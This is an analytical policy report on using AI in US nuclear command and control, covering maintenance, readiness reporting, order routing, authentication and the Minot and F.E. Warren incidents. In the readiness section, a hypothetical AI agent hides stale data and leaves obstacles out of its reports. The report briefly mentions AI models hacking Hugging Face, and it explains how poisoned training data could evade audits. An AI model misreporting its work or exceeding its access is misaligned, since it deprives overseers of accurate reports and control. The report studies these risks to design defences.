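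The eight-year cycle gives some protection against this, because it implies that the Air Force overhauls about 56 of the 450 silos each year, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. If the Air Force relied on a model to decide which overhauls to skip, it would lose a chance to find problems the model had missed. Its technicians would also get less practice, and a missile maintainer takes about six years to train fully.

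The model's record is hard to check because when a technician replaces a part before it fails, nobody learns whether it would have failed unless a depot tests the old part. So maintenance is low-risk in Lin's sense when a model suggests which parts to order and people test its suggestions, but much riskier when a model decides which silos nobody needs to open.

### Crew training and simulators

Missile crews practise launches, equipment faults and emergencies in simulators, and technicians learn on missiles in training silos. Machine learning could vary the exercises so that crews can't memorise them, and repeat the kinds of fault a trainee handles badly. A language model could also play the people trainees talk to during an exercise, such as a confused maintenance chief or a command post that gives incomplete answers.

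Faster training would be useful because the Air Force expects to need 19% more missile launch officers and 10% more maintainers in the peak years of replacing Minuteman III missiles with Sentinel. But there is little evidence that AI would help. A proper test would compare how crews trained with and without AI exercises handle faults that neither group has seen before.

The exercises could also teach the wrong things. McDonnell and colleagues point out that almost all available data come from peacetime, because crises and wars are rare. A model that learned from past exercises would produce more exercises like them, and crews might become very good at exercises without being better prepared for a war. Mistakes would also spread further, because a tutoring program used at all three missile bases could teach the same misreading of a checklist to every crew, whereas a human instructor would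 mislead only one class.

Realistic training simulations can be mistaken for real attacks. Lin recalls that in November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer and caused a false alarm. The tape was convincing because it contained the sensor data that a real attack would produce. A modern simulator could generate such data on demand, along with realistic voices and messages, so the armed forces would have to keep it physically separate from the equipment that crews use on alert.

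### Guarding and access control

Fences, armed guards and the two-person rule protect US nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense also runs a Personnel Reliability Program, which continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties and can remove them for reasons such as drug misuse, money problems or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could sift the large amounts of information this involves and flag items for a person to review. He also thinks AI could recognise authorised staff by patterns such as the way they walk. McDonnell and colleagues also propose autonomous patrols and software that detects unusual activity around storage sites. Neither source reports results from a nuclear site.

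A biometric gate recognises people by their faces or other physical features. In McDonnell and colleagues' example, a malfunction could keep authorised staff away from the weapons, so that they can't carry out a valid order. This would break the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A malfunction could also let unauthorised people in, which would break the "never" half.

Even a face-recognition gate that works perfectly has to trade wrongly rejecting staff against letting in impostors. The software scores how closely each face matches a stored record, and the gate opens if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more staff. If the threshold wrongly rejects 1% of staff and a task needs a team of ten, the whole team gets through at the first attempt only 90% of the time. A lower threshold might raise that to 99% but make an impostor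 several times more likely to get in.

Tests on ordinary days could be misleading about either error. In an emergency, staff might arrive in gas masks or with injuries, and the gate might reject many of them when they are most needed. A guard with a key can let them in, but then security depends on the guard's judgement again. McDonnell and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which guards come to trust the gate and stop noticing people it should have rejected. An adversary could try to cause such errors by tampering with the system's training data.

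Software that looks for disloyal or unstable staff has an even worse false alarm problem than predictive maintenance, because very few people are a threat. In an invented example, 5 of 10,000 people with nuclear duties are dangerous, and a model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags about 104 people, of whom only four or five are dangerous.

If commanders suspended everyone on that list, they would lose more people than the Air Force did after a serious handling error in 2007, when it temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties, according to testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). If a flag led only to a private review, fewer careers would suffer, but reviewers who cleared almost everyone might start to skim the files. Staff might also avoid seeing a counsellor if they thought the software would count it against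 them.

### Readiness reporting

Commanders learn about the state of their forces from unit reports and inspections, which were unreliable long before AI. Retired General Larry Welch, a former head of the Air Force, led a Pentagon advisory group that examined nuclear safety and security after the 2007 error. He told senators that inspections had become so limited that "they don't really demonstrate operational readiness" (*Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The group's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Defense Science Board, 2008) mentions inspections in which a bomber unit had to prepare as few as one aircraft.

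An agent like the one the Air Force wants for Minuteman could, in principle, also collect the status of every missile and write a daily summary. It might detect problems that no single database shows, such as the same part failing at two bases. But it would often have to work with missing data. If each of 60 sources were available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 60 would be available at once only 55% of the time.

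Suppose the agent can't open the maintenance file for one of the three missile wings. It uses last week's copy instead, which lists 130 of the wing's missiles as ready. It adds the 262 ready missiles from the other two wings and reports a total of 392. But a power fault has since disabled 20 of those 130 missiles, so the true number is 372. Every figure comes from a genuine record, but the commander can't tell that a third of the total is a week old. The commander might assign targets to missiles that can't launch, and nobody would hurry to send a repair team.

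Even a low rate of such omissions would matter. If an agent failed to mention a missing source in 5% of cases, a daily report from the 60 sources above would be incomplete, with no warning, about eight times a year.

People also leave obstacles out of their reports, and a unit has an incentive to look readier than it is. But a commander can ask a sergeant how the unit arrived at a number, and the sergeant will usually remember that a file was missing. If an agent gives an explanation at all, it may leave out the same obstacle that its report did.

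A simple program with fixed rules could prevent much of the harm. It would compare the number of records that should have arrived with the number that did, and print the result and the age of each source at the top of the report. The agent would write the summary but could not change the count. The program can't catch a record that arrives on time with wrong contents, so commanders would still need inspectors to visit some of the missiles.

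### Deployment and alert posture

Planners decide which missiles, submarines and bombers are ready at any time, and where they are. Since 2021, the Air Force has been developing models for the change from Minuteman III to Sentinel missiles. One of them, the "alert availability" model, helps planners balance converting silos against keeping the required number of missiles on alert. GAO does not describe it as machine learning. Adding a machine-learning component could help predict repair delays and bad weather, and search far more possible schedules than a planner could.

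The cheapest schedule may alarm other countries. For example, a base might have 20 bombers, of which about five are normally ready to fly. If the runway is due to close next month, a scheduling program might bring all the maintenance forward, so that 16 bombers become ready in the same week. It might also recall crews from leave and move tanker aircraft to the base. Each step would save money, but to a foreign analyst studying satellite images, the activity would look much like preparation for an attack.

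The foreign analyst may also have AI. McDonnell and colleagues describe a system that monitors an adversary's nuclear forces and overweights routine changes in their movements. Its output feeds a second system that warns national leaders, who may then decide to use nuclear weapons because of a misunderstanding. McDonnell and colleagues also suggest that AI could improve early warning by detecting abnormal concentrations of military personnel and equipment, but the imaginary scheduling program has just created such a concentration. The two countries' systems might each work as designed and still cause a crisis together. Neither country could easily test for this because it has no access to the other's software.

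Planners could limit how many bombers become ready at once or announce large movements beforehand, though either would give up some of the savings. Keeping a steady number of bombers ready also has diplomatic value, because leaders sometimes raise the alert level to warn an adversary. If a program changed that number every week to save money, an adversary would find it harder to recognise a deliberate warning.

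Better tracking by an adversary makes these decisions harder. Missile submarines survive an attack by hiding, and Lin warns that AI combined with advanced sensors might locate them, which could tempt an adversary to strike first. Mobile missile launchers, which Russia, China and North Korea use, face a similar threat on land. Suppose a launcher leaves its garrison at 40 kilometres an hour. If an adversary needs three hours to find the launcher in a satellite image and send a weapon, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 square kilometres. If AI cuts the delay to half an hour, the circle shrinks by a factor of 36, to about 1,260 square kilometres. Both areas would be smaller in practice because roads limit where the launcher can go.

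Physical limits protect submarines more, since AI can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. But McDonnell and colleagues note that outsiders find it hard to judge how well an AI system performs. A government may therefore not know how well an adversary can track its submarines, and might fear for them even if they were still safe.

A government that fears its forces will be tracked takes a risk whether it disperses them early or late. If it waits, an attack could destroy launchers in their garrisons and submarines in port. If it disperses them early, the adversary may see them leave, follow them, and interpret the movement as preparation for an attack. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could help hide weapons and plan the use of decoys. This might make the forces safer, but decoys would also put more vehicles on the roads for the adversary to interpret.

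### Would a learned component have caught the Minot error?

The 2007 error began with routine maintenance planning, so it is a good test of the view that force management is low-risk. On 30 August a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crews thought all the missiles on board were inert. The warheads were missing for more than 36 hours before anyone noticed, according to Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing.

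The Air Force was moving cruise missiles without warheads to Barksdale in sets of six, each set on a pylon that hangs under a bomber's wing. The Defense Science Board found that staff at Minot had replaced one pylon in the plan with another whose missiles contained parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan, but the documents that crews used for daily work still listed the original pylon, whose warheads nobody had removed.

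Four groups should then have checked the missiles. The crew that opened the storage building did not check them properly, and the crew that towed them, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew did not follow their procedures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that one officer from the flight crew inspected a single pylon, which happened to carry the inert missiles. The bomber sat at Barksdale for nine hours before crews came to unload it. A convoy crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

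Four checks should have made such an error very unlikely, but they were not independent, because the crews all believed the missiles were inert. A machine-learning component that relied on the daily work documents would also have treated the missiles as inert.

Software that compared the movement plan with the daily documents would probably have caught the error before anyone towed the missiles away. It would not have needed machine learning, since a fixed rule can compare two lists of serial numbers. An AI agent might have helped if the lists were in different formats on separate systems, as much of the Minuteman data is. But it would have had to read both lists, and someone would have had to act on its warning. The crews had already stopped doing four required checks, so they might have ignored the warning too.

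A camera with a classifier would have had little chance of telling which missiles were armed, because missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside. Crews were supposed to mark the inert ones clearly. They had once used placards and orange cones, but by 2007 crews at Minot used only a single sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. A classifier could have checked for that sheet, but a missing sheet might have meant only that someone had forgotten it.

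Software that looks for unusual behaviour might have detected that the crews were rushing. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but that day crews were connecting the trailer to the towing vehicle before it was finished. Such shortcuts had become routine, however, so a model trained on the base's own records would have treated them as normal, and it might have rated a careful crew as more unusual than a careless one.

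The plan change was sensible maintenance planning. A model that tracked the remaining life of each part might well have recommended the same swap, and would probably recommend such swaps more often than people do. Each swap is another chance for a document to go out of date, so even if every recommendation were correct, a mismatch between documents could still send live warheads to the wrong place. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back an older safeguard for bomber weapons, a signed handover in which each crew checks the serial numbers, which would help whether a person or a model had chosen the pylon.

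## Could machine learning help an order get through?

Some of the officers planning the next generation of NC3 want AI to help deliver orders. In 2025 Major General Ty Neuman, director of strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, the headquarters for the Air Force's bombers and missiles, said AI should determine the "fastest and most secure pathway" from the decision-maker to the forces. He expected signals to travel over so many routes, some of them compromised, that a human operator could not tell which was safest. In these remarks, reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he described a goal and did not mention any tests.

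Hays also writes that AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack, route messages around the damage and help the network recover faster than human operators could. His example is a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop software agents that defend military networks, but he gives no results from it. He also describes the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which uses AI and mesh networks, where stations relay messages for one another. The Air Force has not formally brought that system into nuclear operations.

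### Five jobs for a learned component

Machine learning could detect interference, choose frequencies and paths, find failed equipment, restore a damaged network and prioritize traffic. It is not publicly known to do any of these jobs on a link that carries US nuclear orders.

A receiver would sense interference by measuring signal strength across a radio band many times a second. A classifier trained on labelled recordings could then distinguish between lightning, a faulty amplifier and a jammer. Operators would wait out lightning, repair a faulty amplifier and change frequency to avoid a jammer. Training data would be hard to find for the conditions that matter most, those after a nuclear explosion. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962, so developers would have to rely on simulations and old measurements of the effects on radio signals. If the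 simulations were wrong, the classifier might label the effects of an explosion as jamming.

Software can also change frequency when it detects interference. Bluetooth headsets do this with fixed rules, skipping channels that lose too much data. A learning program could also predict which shortwave frequencies will work at a given hour, but to keep its predictions current, it would sometimes have to try frequencies that it rated as poor. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a US Navy officer's master's thesis, explains that learning programs include a part that suggests such experiments, which may reduce performance now in return for better results later. That trade-off makes sense over thousands of routine messages but not for a launch order, so designers would have to confine the experiments to test messages.

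Choosing a path works in a similar way. A route with two links that each work 90% of the time delivers 81% of messages, which is better than a single link that works 75% of the time. Software with fixed rules can make this comparison. Machine learning would supply the estimates, for example by predicting that a satellite link is about to fail.

However, the war room already sends a launch order over several channels at once, so it doesn't need to choose a path. The order is so short that it uses little capacity on most of them. Path selection is more useful for warning data and status reports, which can be too large to send over every channel. Using Neuman's idea to send a launch order only over the best path would make delivery less reliable.

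Finding failed equipment is probably the safest of the five jobs. A model would learn a transmitter's normal temperature, power use and error rate, and alert technicians when any of these changed. Hays puts routine monitoring of communications links in the lowest of his three risk categories. False alarms would be common, as they would be when looking for faults in missiles, but technicians could often check a radio link in seconds by sending a test message, without opening a silo.

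Restoring a network is more ambitious. McDonnell and colleagues imagine AI finding and connecting substitutes from other military, commercial or allied systems after an enemy disables some communications satellites. They also suggest that swarms of very small satellites could move into position to replace a lost service. Such substitutes would work only if the armed forces had prepared for them. A bomber that lacks the right terminal or encryption keys can't receive a message from an allied satellite, even if the software finds the satellite.

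Ranking traffic means deciding which messages go first when a link can't carry them all. A language model could judge which of several hundred damage reports a commander needs most. Orders don't require that judgement, since a fixed rule can always send them first.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

A learned component could improve every path and still make an order less likely to arrive. In an invented example, four independent paths again each deliver an order with probability 0.7, so all four fail 0.81% of the time.

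Now suppose a learned controller, which adjusts the radio settings and routes of all four paths, raises each probability to 0.8. The chance that all four fail drops to

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%

But the controller is a new part that all the paths share. If a fault in it disables all four 2% of the time, the total chance of failure is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2%

This is more than two and a half times the failure rate without the controller. If *c* is the probability of the shared fault, the controller pays only when

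*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.0016 < 0.0081

which means that *c* must be below about 0.65%. A better controller would hardly relax this limit. Even if it made each path perfect, the shared fault would have to stay below 0.81%, the rate at which the four original paths all fail.

The condition of the network matters much more. Suppose an attack has reduced each path's chance of working to 0.4, and the controller raises it to 0.5. Leaving aside the shared fault, the controller cuts the order's chance of failing from 13% to 6.3%, so it helps as long as the chance of the shared fault stays below about 7%. The same controller could therefore make an order less likely to get through on an ordinary day but more likely to after an attack. However, the controller's fault rate might also rise after an attack, because its training data did not cover those conditions.

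These calculations leave out a lot. They count an order as either delivered or lost, although an order that arrives late may be useless and one that arrives altered may be worse than no order. They treat the paths as independent, although one explosion could damage several. They also assume that the controller fails at random, whereas an enemy who discovered a fault could wait to exploit it until the day of an attack.

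STRATCOM collects some figures on the delivery of orders. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that the command released under the Freedom of Information Act. (Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute is not the Peter Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.) The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and complete every step needed to commit a weapon in time. STRATCOM tracks this figure separately from a weapon's probability of arrival.

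The instruction also sets grades for the radio link between airborne launch control aircraft and missile silos. Connectivity of 99% over a year is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. The results are secret. Even if they were published, they would not be enough to judge whether a shared controller was worth having, because a score for one link does not measure how often several links fail together. Hayes adds that networks with AI will need measures that the instruction lacks, including one for the reliability of the algorithms.

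### Shifts of authority

A network can deliver an order on time and still change who takes part in the decision. Hays lists several such faults and rates them medium risk, which in his scheme means they could impair decisions, cause more errors or create instability.

In one of them, software rearranges the communications paths and accidentally leaves out a key decision-maker. Hays calls the result a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. Suppose an attack cuts the main link to the President's aircraft during an emergency conference. The software's developers trained it to reconnect as many stations as it can, as quickly as it can. It connects the Pentagon to an airborne command post with a strong signal, drops the President's aircraft because that link keeps failing, and logs most of the network as restored. The President still has sole legal authority, but the officers left in the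 conference now receive the warning data and the forces' reports. They may have to decide what to do next, although nobody chose to give them that role.

Automated routing can also create bottlenecks if a controller sends too much traffic over the link it rates best. On a slow channel that needs 24 seconds to send a launch order, an order behind 20 messages of the same length would wait eight minutes, four times as long as the war room has in Blair's timeline. Putting orders first would cut the wait to 24 seconds at most, but the controller could still delay the reports that leaders need before they decide.

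Hays also warns that routing software could cut off command posts by accident. Many networks use acknowledgements to determine whether a station is working. But submerged submarines avoid transmitting to keep their position hidden, and a damaged bunker may be able to receive messages but not send them. If the software treated silence as failure and stopped sending to such stations, it would cut off forces and commanders that could still act. The opposite fault, which Hays calls selective amplification, would spread some reports more widely than others. A general who received the same report from three headquarters might think it had been confirmed, even though all three had got it from one sensor.

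McDonnell and colleagues describe a more dangerous hypothetical case, in which a country combines two AI systems. One grants launch authority to the highest-ranking surviving official who can still communicate with the forces, and the other sends out launch orders automatically. If the first system malfunctioned, the second could distribute an unauthorised order, with little time for anyone to stop it.

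The first system could mistake a living president with a broken antenna for a dead one, because the two are hard to distinguish from network data alone. It might then give authority to a subordinate while the president was still trying to make contact. The second system would attach genuine codes to the subordinate's order, so the crews' authentication check would not reveal the mistake. Testing the two systems separately could also miss it, because the system that decides who may give an order is not the one that sends it. There is no public evidence that any country has built this pair of AI systems, although the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system, for a similar emergency.

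### The outage at F.E. Warren

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact for about 45 minutes with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the land-based missile force at the time.

The squadron's five launch control centres regularly query the missiles about their condition over a shared network of buried cables, and each centre has to wait its turn to transmit. One centre had been transmitting in the wrong time slot, according to an Air Force spokesman quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Crews restored contact by isolating the faulty centre and shutting it down, according to the head of Global Strike Command in the magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

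The fault came from routine maintenance. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) reports that a replacement circuit card was an eighth of an inch short of fully entering its slot. The same problem had occurred in 1998, but the Air Force had not acted on some of the recommendations from that incident. One was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing any of them, to check that they were level. The investigators thought this check might have prevented the 2010 outage completely.

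The squadron's five centres could back each other up, but one badly fitted card jammed them all. If each had failed independently 1% of the time, all five would have failed together only once in ten billion times. Noonan, a former missile officer, told a panel that he had seen contact with a single missile fail three or four times in 300 day-long shifts, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Those ordinary failures would not have helped anyone predict losing contact with a whole squadron.

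Experts disagreed about how serious the outage was. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, 2010) that they could have fired the missiles through backup systems, including airborne launch control, but had not activated the backups because the country was not on high alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* concluded that the outage did not affect the nuclear arsenal's overall effectiveness, because other forces and launch methods were available.

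Blair was more worried about an unauthorised launch. He wrote in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel one. By his account, the missiles would have launched after about 30 minutes if no crew cancelled the launch. The outage lasted longer than that, and security teams needed several hours to inspect all 50 sites. Blair called this a remote worst case, since it also required a rogue crew or an intruder with the right codes, and the Pentagon dismissed it as implausible. His argument is compatible with the official one, since the outage weakened the "never" half of the always/never requirement even though the backups protected the "always" half.

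Machine learning would probably have made little difference. The straightedge check would have worked without any data. Once the outage began, software might have found the faulty centre in seconds, but a fixed rule would have been enough because engineers know in advance when each centre should transmit. Some aircraft and car networks enforce such a rule with a device called a bus guardian, which blocks any unit that transmits outside its time slot. A machine-learning monitor would also have had very few similar failures to learn from. Rerouting messages over the same cables would not have helped while one centre was jamming them. The alternative was a radio link from an aircraft, which people had to decide to activate.

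A machine learning component might have made the incident more dangerous. In an example from McDonnell and colleagues, a technical fault cuts a headquarters off from several warning sensors, and an AI system flags the loss of contact as a likely attack. At F.E. Warren, the Air Force sent security teams to inspect the silos, and they found no sign of an intrusion.

### Adaptive networks or fixed links?

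The argument for adaptive networks is strongest for the period after an attack. Nobody can list in advance every combination of stations that might survive, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that software with fixed rules often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. They think automation may help launch orders get through when communications are damaged. The people who would otherwise repair the network might be dead, or part of a small, overloaded team aboard an aircraft.

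McDonnell and colleagues also argue that relaying orders faster would give leaders more time to decide. The gain would be small in Blair's timeline. Even if software cut the war room's two minutes to zero, the President would have about nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

Supporters of fixed links can point to a good peacetime record, but that record may be a poor guide to how the network would behave under attack. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost connectivity with the nuclear force once in 27 months. He also said, in testimony that Hayes quotes, that he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because its builders had put it together 50 years earlier through different pathways and structures. The network has more than 250 components, so it is complex even if a single radio link may be simple.

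Fixed links are also easier to keep separate. An extreme example was the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the United States developed in 1961. Cortino and Murphy describe it as a device that a missile would carry aloft to broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them. Few faults on the ground could have disabled both the rocket and the ordinary radio stations. By contrast, Cortino and Murphy warn that the Pentagon is moving NC3 onto internet-like networks that may not have been proven in every kind of damaged environment.

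AI could create further shared dependencies because it needs data from many sources. In Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024), General Cotton said that STRATCOM had to centralise its data before it could make full use of AI, and that it still had "a long way to go". Centralised data would help a controller see the whole network, but an error in it could affect every path at once.

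Hays supports using AI to make communications more resilient, but he wants designers to put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, so that one failure does not spread through the whole system. That priority favours fixed links for the launch order, which the war room can send everywhere at once. Adaptive software is more useful for conferences, warning data and status reports, which change from minute to minute and need more capacity.

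### A design that keeps both

A network can use a learned controller on some paths and not on the others. The table uses the same invented figures as above: fixed paths work 70% of the time, controlled paths work 80% of the time, and a fault disables all the controlled paths 2% of the time.

| Controlled paths | Fixed paths | Chance that the order is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.58% |
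| 2 | 2 | 0.53% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.2% |

A network with two fixed paths and two run by the controller would lose fewer orders than one with four fixed paths, but it would lose more if the controller ran all four. The best split depends on the figures, but the fixed paths must not rely on the controller or anything else that can fail with it. If both pairs used the same encryption unit or clock, much of the benefit could disappear.

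Separate paths would not prevent the shifts of authority that Hays describes, so the controller would also need limits that it could not change:

- The war room sends every order over all the fixed paths. The controller can send extra copies but can't cancel or delay the originals.
- A fixed rule puts orders ahead of all other traffic, and the controller ranks only the rest.
- A fixed list names the people and command posts that must stay connected. If the controller can't reach one of them, it keeps trying and alerts an operator.
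- Only people decide who holds launch authority. The software can report that it has lost contact with the President, but it can't name a successor.
- If the controller stops responding, a simple timer returns the radios to preset frequencies and routes. The timer would not catch a controller that kept running but made bad choices.

This design costs more than either alternative because the armed forces would have to maintain two kinds of equipment, train crews on both, and protect additional places where someone might try to insert a false order. The fixed links would also look wasteful in peacetime if the adaptive network carried nearly all the traffic, and they might be cut in a future budget review. Crews would need to send test orders over the fixed links regularly, with the controller switched off, to find out whether those links still worked.

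## Could AI help someone forge, alter or block an order?

AI would probably help an adversary more with blocking an order, or misleading the people who give it, than with forging one. A forger needs secret codes, which a convincing voice or fluent text can't replace. To block an order, an adversary could try to make routing software cut a commander off, a failure that could also happen by accident.

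Security engineers want a message to have four properties. Authenticity means it comes from an authorised source, and integrity means nobody has changed it. Availability means it arrives in time to be useful. Freshness means it is not a recording of an earlier message. Authenticating a nuclear order means checking its authenticity and integrity.

| Property | What happens if it fails | Usual protection | How AI could add to the threat |
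|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Crews accept an impostor's order | A code that depends on a secret key | Helping to steal keys or find flaws in the mathematics |
| Integrity | Crews carry out a different order from the one sent | A keyed code that covers the whole text | Helping intruders reach the computers that prepare the text |
| Availability | The order arrives late or never | Several independent channels | Better jamming, or corrupted software on the links |
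| Freshness | Crews act on an old order | A counter, a clock or single-use codes | Very little, since anyone can copy a message without AI |

A loss of availability weakens the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and a loss of authenticity weakens the "never" half. A loss of integrity or freshness can weaken either half, because an altered or replayed order could lead crews to launch or to stop.

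### Why error detection is not authentication

Check digits, a simple kind of checksum, can catch an accidental error in a plan number. The sender calculates them by a public rule, such as adding the digits of the text and keeping the last digit of the sum. If the text is 417, the check digit is 2. If static turns the 7 into an 8, the receiver's sum ends in 3 instead of 2, so the receiver rejects the message. But someone who changed the 7 on purpose could also change the check digit to 3, and the message would pass. More elaborate checksums have the same weakness if anyone can calculate them.

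A keyed code, or message authentication code, mixes a secret key into the calculation. The sender and receiver both have the key. Anyone who changes the text also has to supply a new code, and if the design is sound, they can only guess it. A guess at an *n*-bit code succeeds with probability

P = 2⁻ⁿ

For 32 bits, the chance is about 1 in 4.3 billion. The formats of US emergency action messages are secret, so nobody outside the system knows the figure for a launch order.

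Slow channels also limit how often a forger can guess. If an order takes 24 seconds to send, as in the earlier example, one channel can carry at most 3,600 guesses a day. A forger who guessed continuously for a year would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of matching a 32-bit code, and operators would have noticed long before then. A 128-bit code would make guessing hopeless and, at the same 50 bits per second, would take only 2.6 seconds to send.

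A keyed code does not improve availability and can reduce it, because the receiver rejects a message with one wrong character, whether an enemy or static caused the error. Designers can limit this problem by adding an error-correcting code, which lets the receiver repair accidental damage before it checks the keyed code.

Encryption alone does not guarantee that a message arrives unaltered. With some ciphers, changing one bit of the encrypted text changes the same bit of the decrypted message, so the receiver could read a different order and see no sign of tampering.

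A keyed code doesn't show that a message is new, because the code still matches if someone records the message and resends it. A counter inside the message lets the receiver reject repeats. The receiver has to tolerate gaps in the numbering, because a submarine may have missed several messages.

AI can't improve a forger's odds against some kinds of code. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have known how to build codes that use a fresh random key for each message and leave a forger only able to guess, however much computing power or ingenuity they have. Somebody has to deliver those keys in advance. Nuclear crews already receive sealed authenticators, but public accounts do not reveal whether these work in the same way. Most everyday systems reuse their keys and assume that nobody can work them out from the messages. AI could help an adversary work out those keys or get around the code altogether.

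### Cloned voices

Software can now imitate a person's voice from recordings, and there are many hours of recordings of any president. In an emergency conference, where people share information by voice, an impostor could pose as a commander and say that radar had confirmed an attack. The impostor would first have to get onto a secure line.

A cloned voice could not supply the code on the President's card or the codes in a launch order, so it would fail both the war room's identity check and the crews' authentication.

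The greater danger is a genuine order based on false information. If the President believed the false radar report and ordered a strike, the identity code, the message code and the unlock codes would all be correct, because none of them depends on the reasons for the order.

Voice cloning could also cause delay even if nobody uses it, because officers who know about it might hesitate when they hear the real President's voice. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, one extra minute of checking would use up a seventh of the President's time to deliberate.

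Force management may be more exposed to forgery than force direction because it probably relies more on ordinary phone calls, emails and work orders. A caller imitating a maintenance chief's voice might persuade a unit to take working equipment out of service. The crews at Minot moved live warheads because of an out-of-date document, although nobody was trying to deceive them. Calling back on a known number would defeat most fake calls, even if the voice was convincing.

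### Intrusion into the systems around the code

If an intruder controls the computer that adds the code, the computer may add a valid code to a false text, so the intruder doesn't need to break the code. The security of an order therefore also depends on the software that prepares it, the companies that supply the equipment, and the tools that technicians connect for maintenance.

AI is making intrusion easier. More than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither the warning nor the incident specifically concerned nuclear systems.

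Nuclear networks should be harder to break into than company networks. Much of the equipment is old and obscure, and its documentation is secret, so an attacker's AI would have little to work from. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, includes a proposal to use air gaps to keep AI agents from spreading into a system. An air gap physically separates the system from other networks, but software updates, spare parts and maintenance laptops still have to cross it.

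Modernisation will remove some of the protection that old equipment provides. Hays warns that moving from analogue to digital technology brings cyber and supply-chain problems that the older systems lacked or had in a different form.

Intruders would find it easier to block an order than to forge one. They might block it just by crashing enough message terminals, but a forged order would need valid codes, the right format and a plan number that the crew's equipment accepts. AI-assisted intrusion is therefore a greater threat to "always" than to "never", unless the intruder reaches a computer that already holds the codes.

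### Poisoned training data

An adversary can also compromise a system that uses machine learning by corrupting the examples from which its model learns, which is called data poisoning. For instance, an adversary might add doctored recordings to the training data of a program that identifies radio interference, so that the program learns to label one unusual jamming pattern as lightning. The program would still do well on ordinary tests, because they would not include that pattern. If the poisoning happened before approval, inspectors who compared the program with the approved version would find no difference.

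The Federation of American Scientists workshop considered the risk of poisoning still high, partly because AI systems are not yet transparent enough. Checking the data by hand is slow. Suppose 100 of a million recordings are doctored. An auditor who examines 1,000 at random has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of seeing even one of them. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 recordings, and the auditor would also have to recognise a doctored recording.

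The damage from poisoning a learned component depends on where designers put it. Suppose a learned filter cleans up a radio signal, and fixed software then checks the keyed code. A poisoned filter can garble genuine orders so that the check rejects them, but it can't create a valid order without the key, except by a lucky guess. If a learned component instead judged whether a damaged code was close enough to accept, poisoning it could let forgeries through.

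In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a general policy, which Hays quotes, that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities". Keeping learned components out of the code check would be a simple way to follow that policy.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It cited the existing worry about quantum computers and recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

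Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details three days later in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) post-quantum standards. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, rather than over several years.

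The companies did not name the weakened algorithms, so outside experts have tried to infer them from the NSA's guidance. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) thinks they are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web's traffic. He notes that the NSA tells operators to look for these curves but still allows RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin also concludes, in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough.

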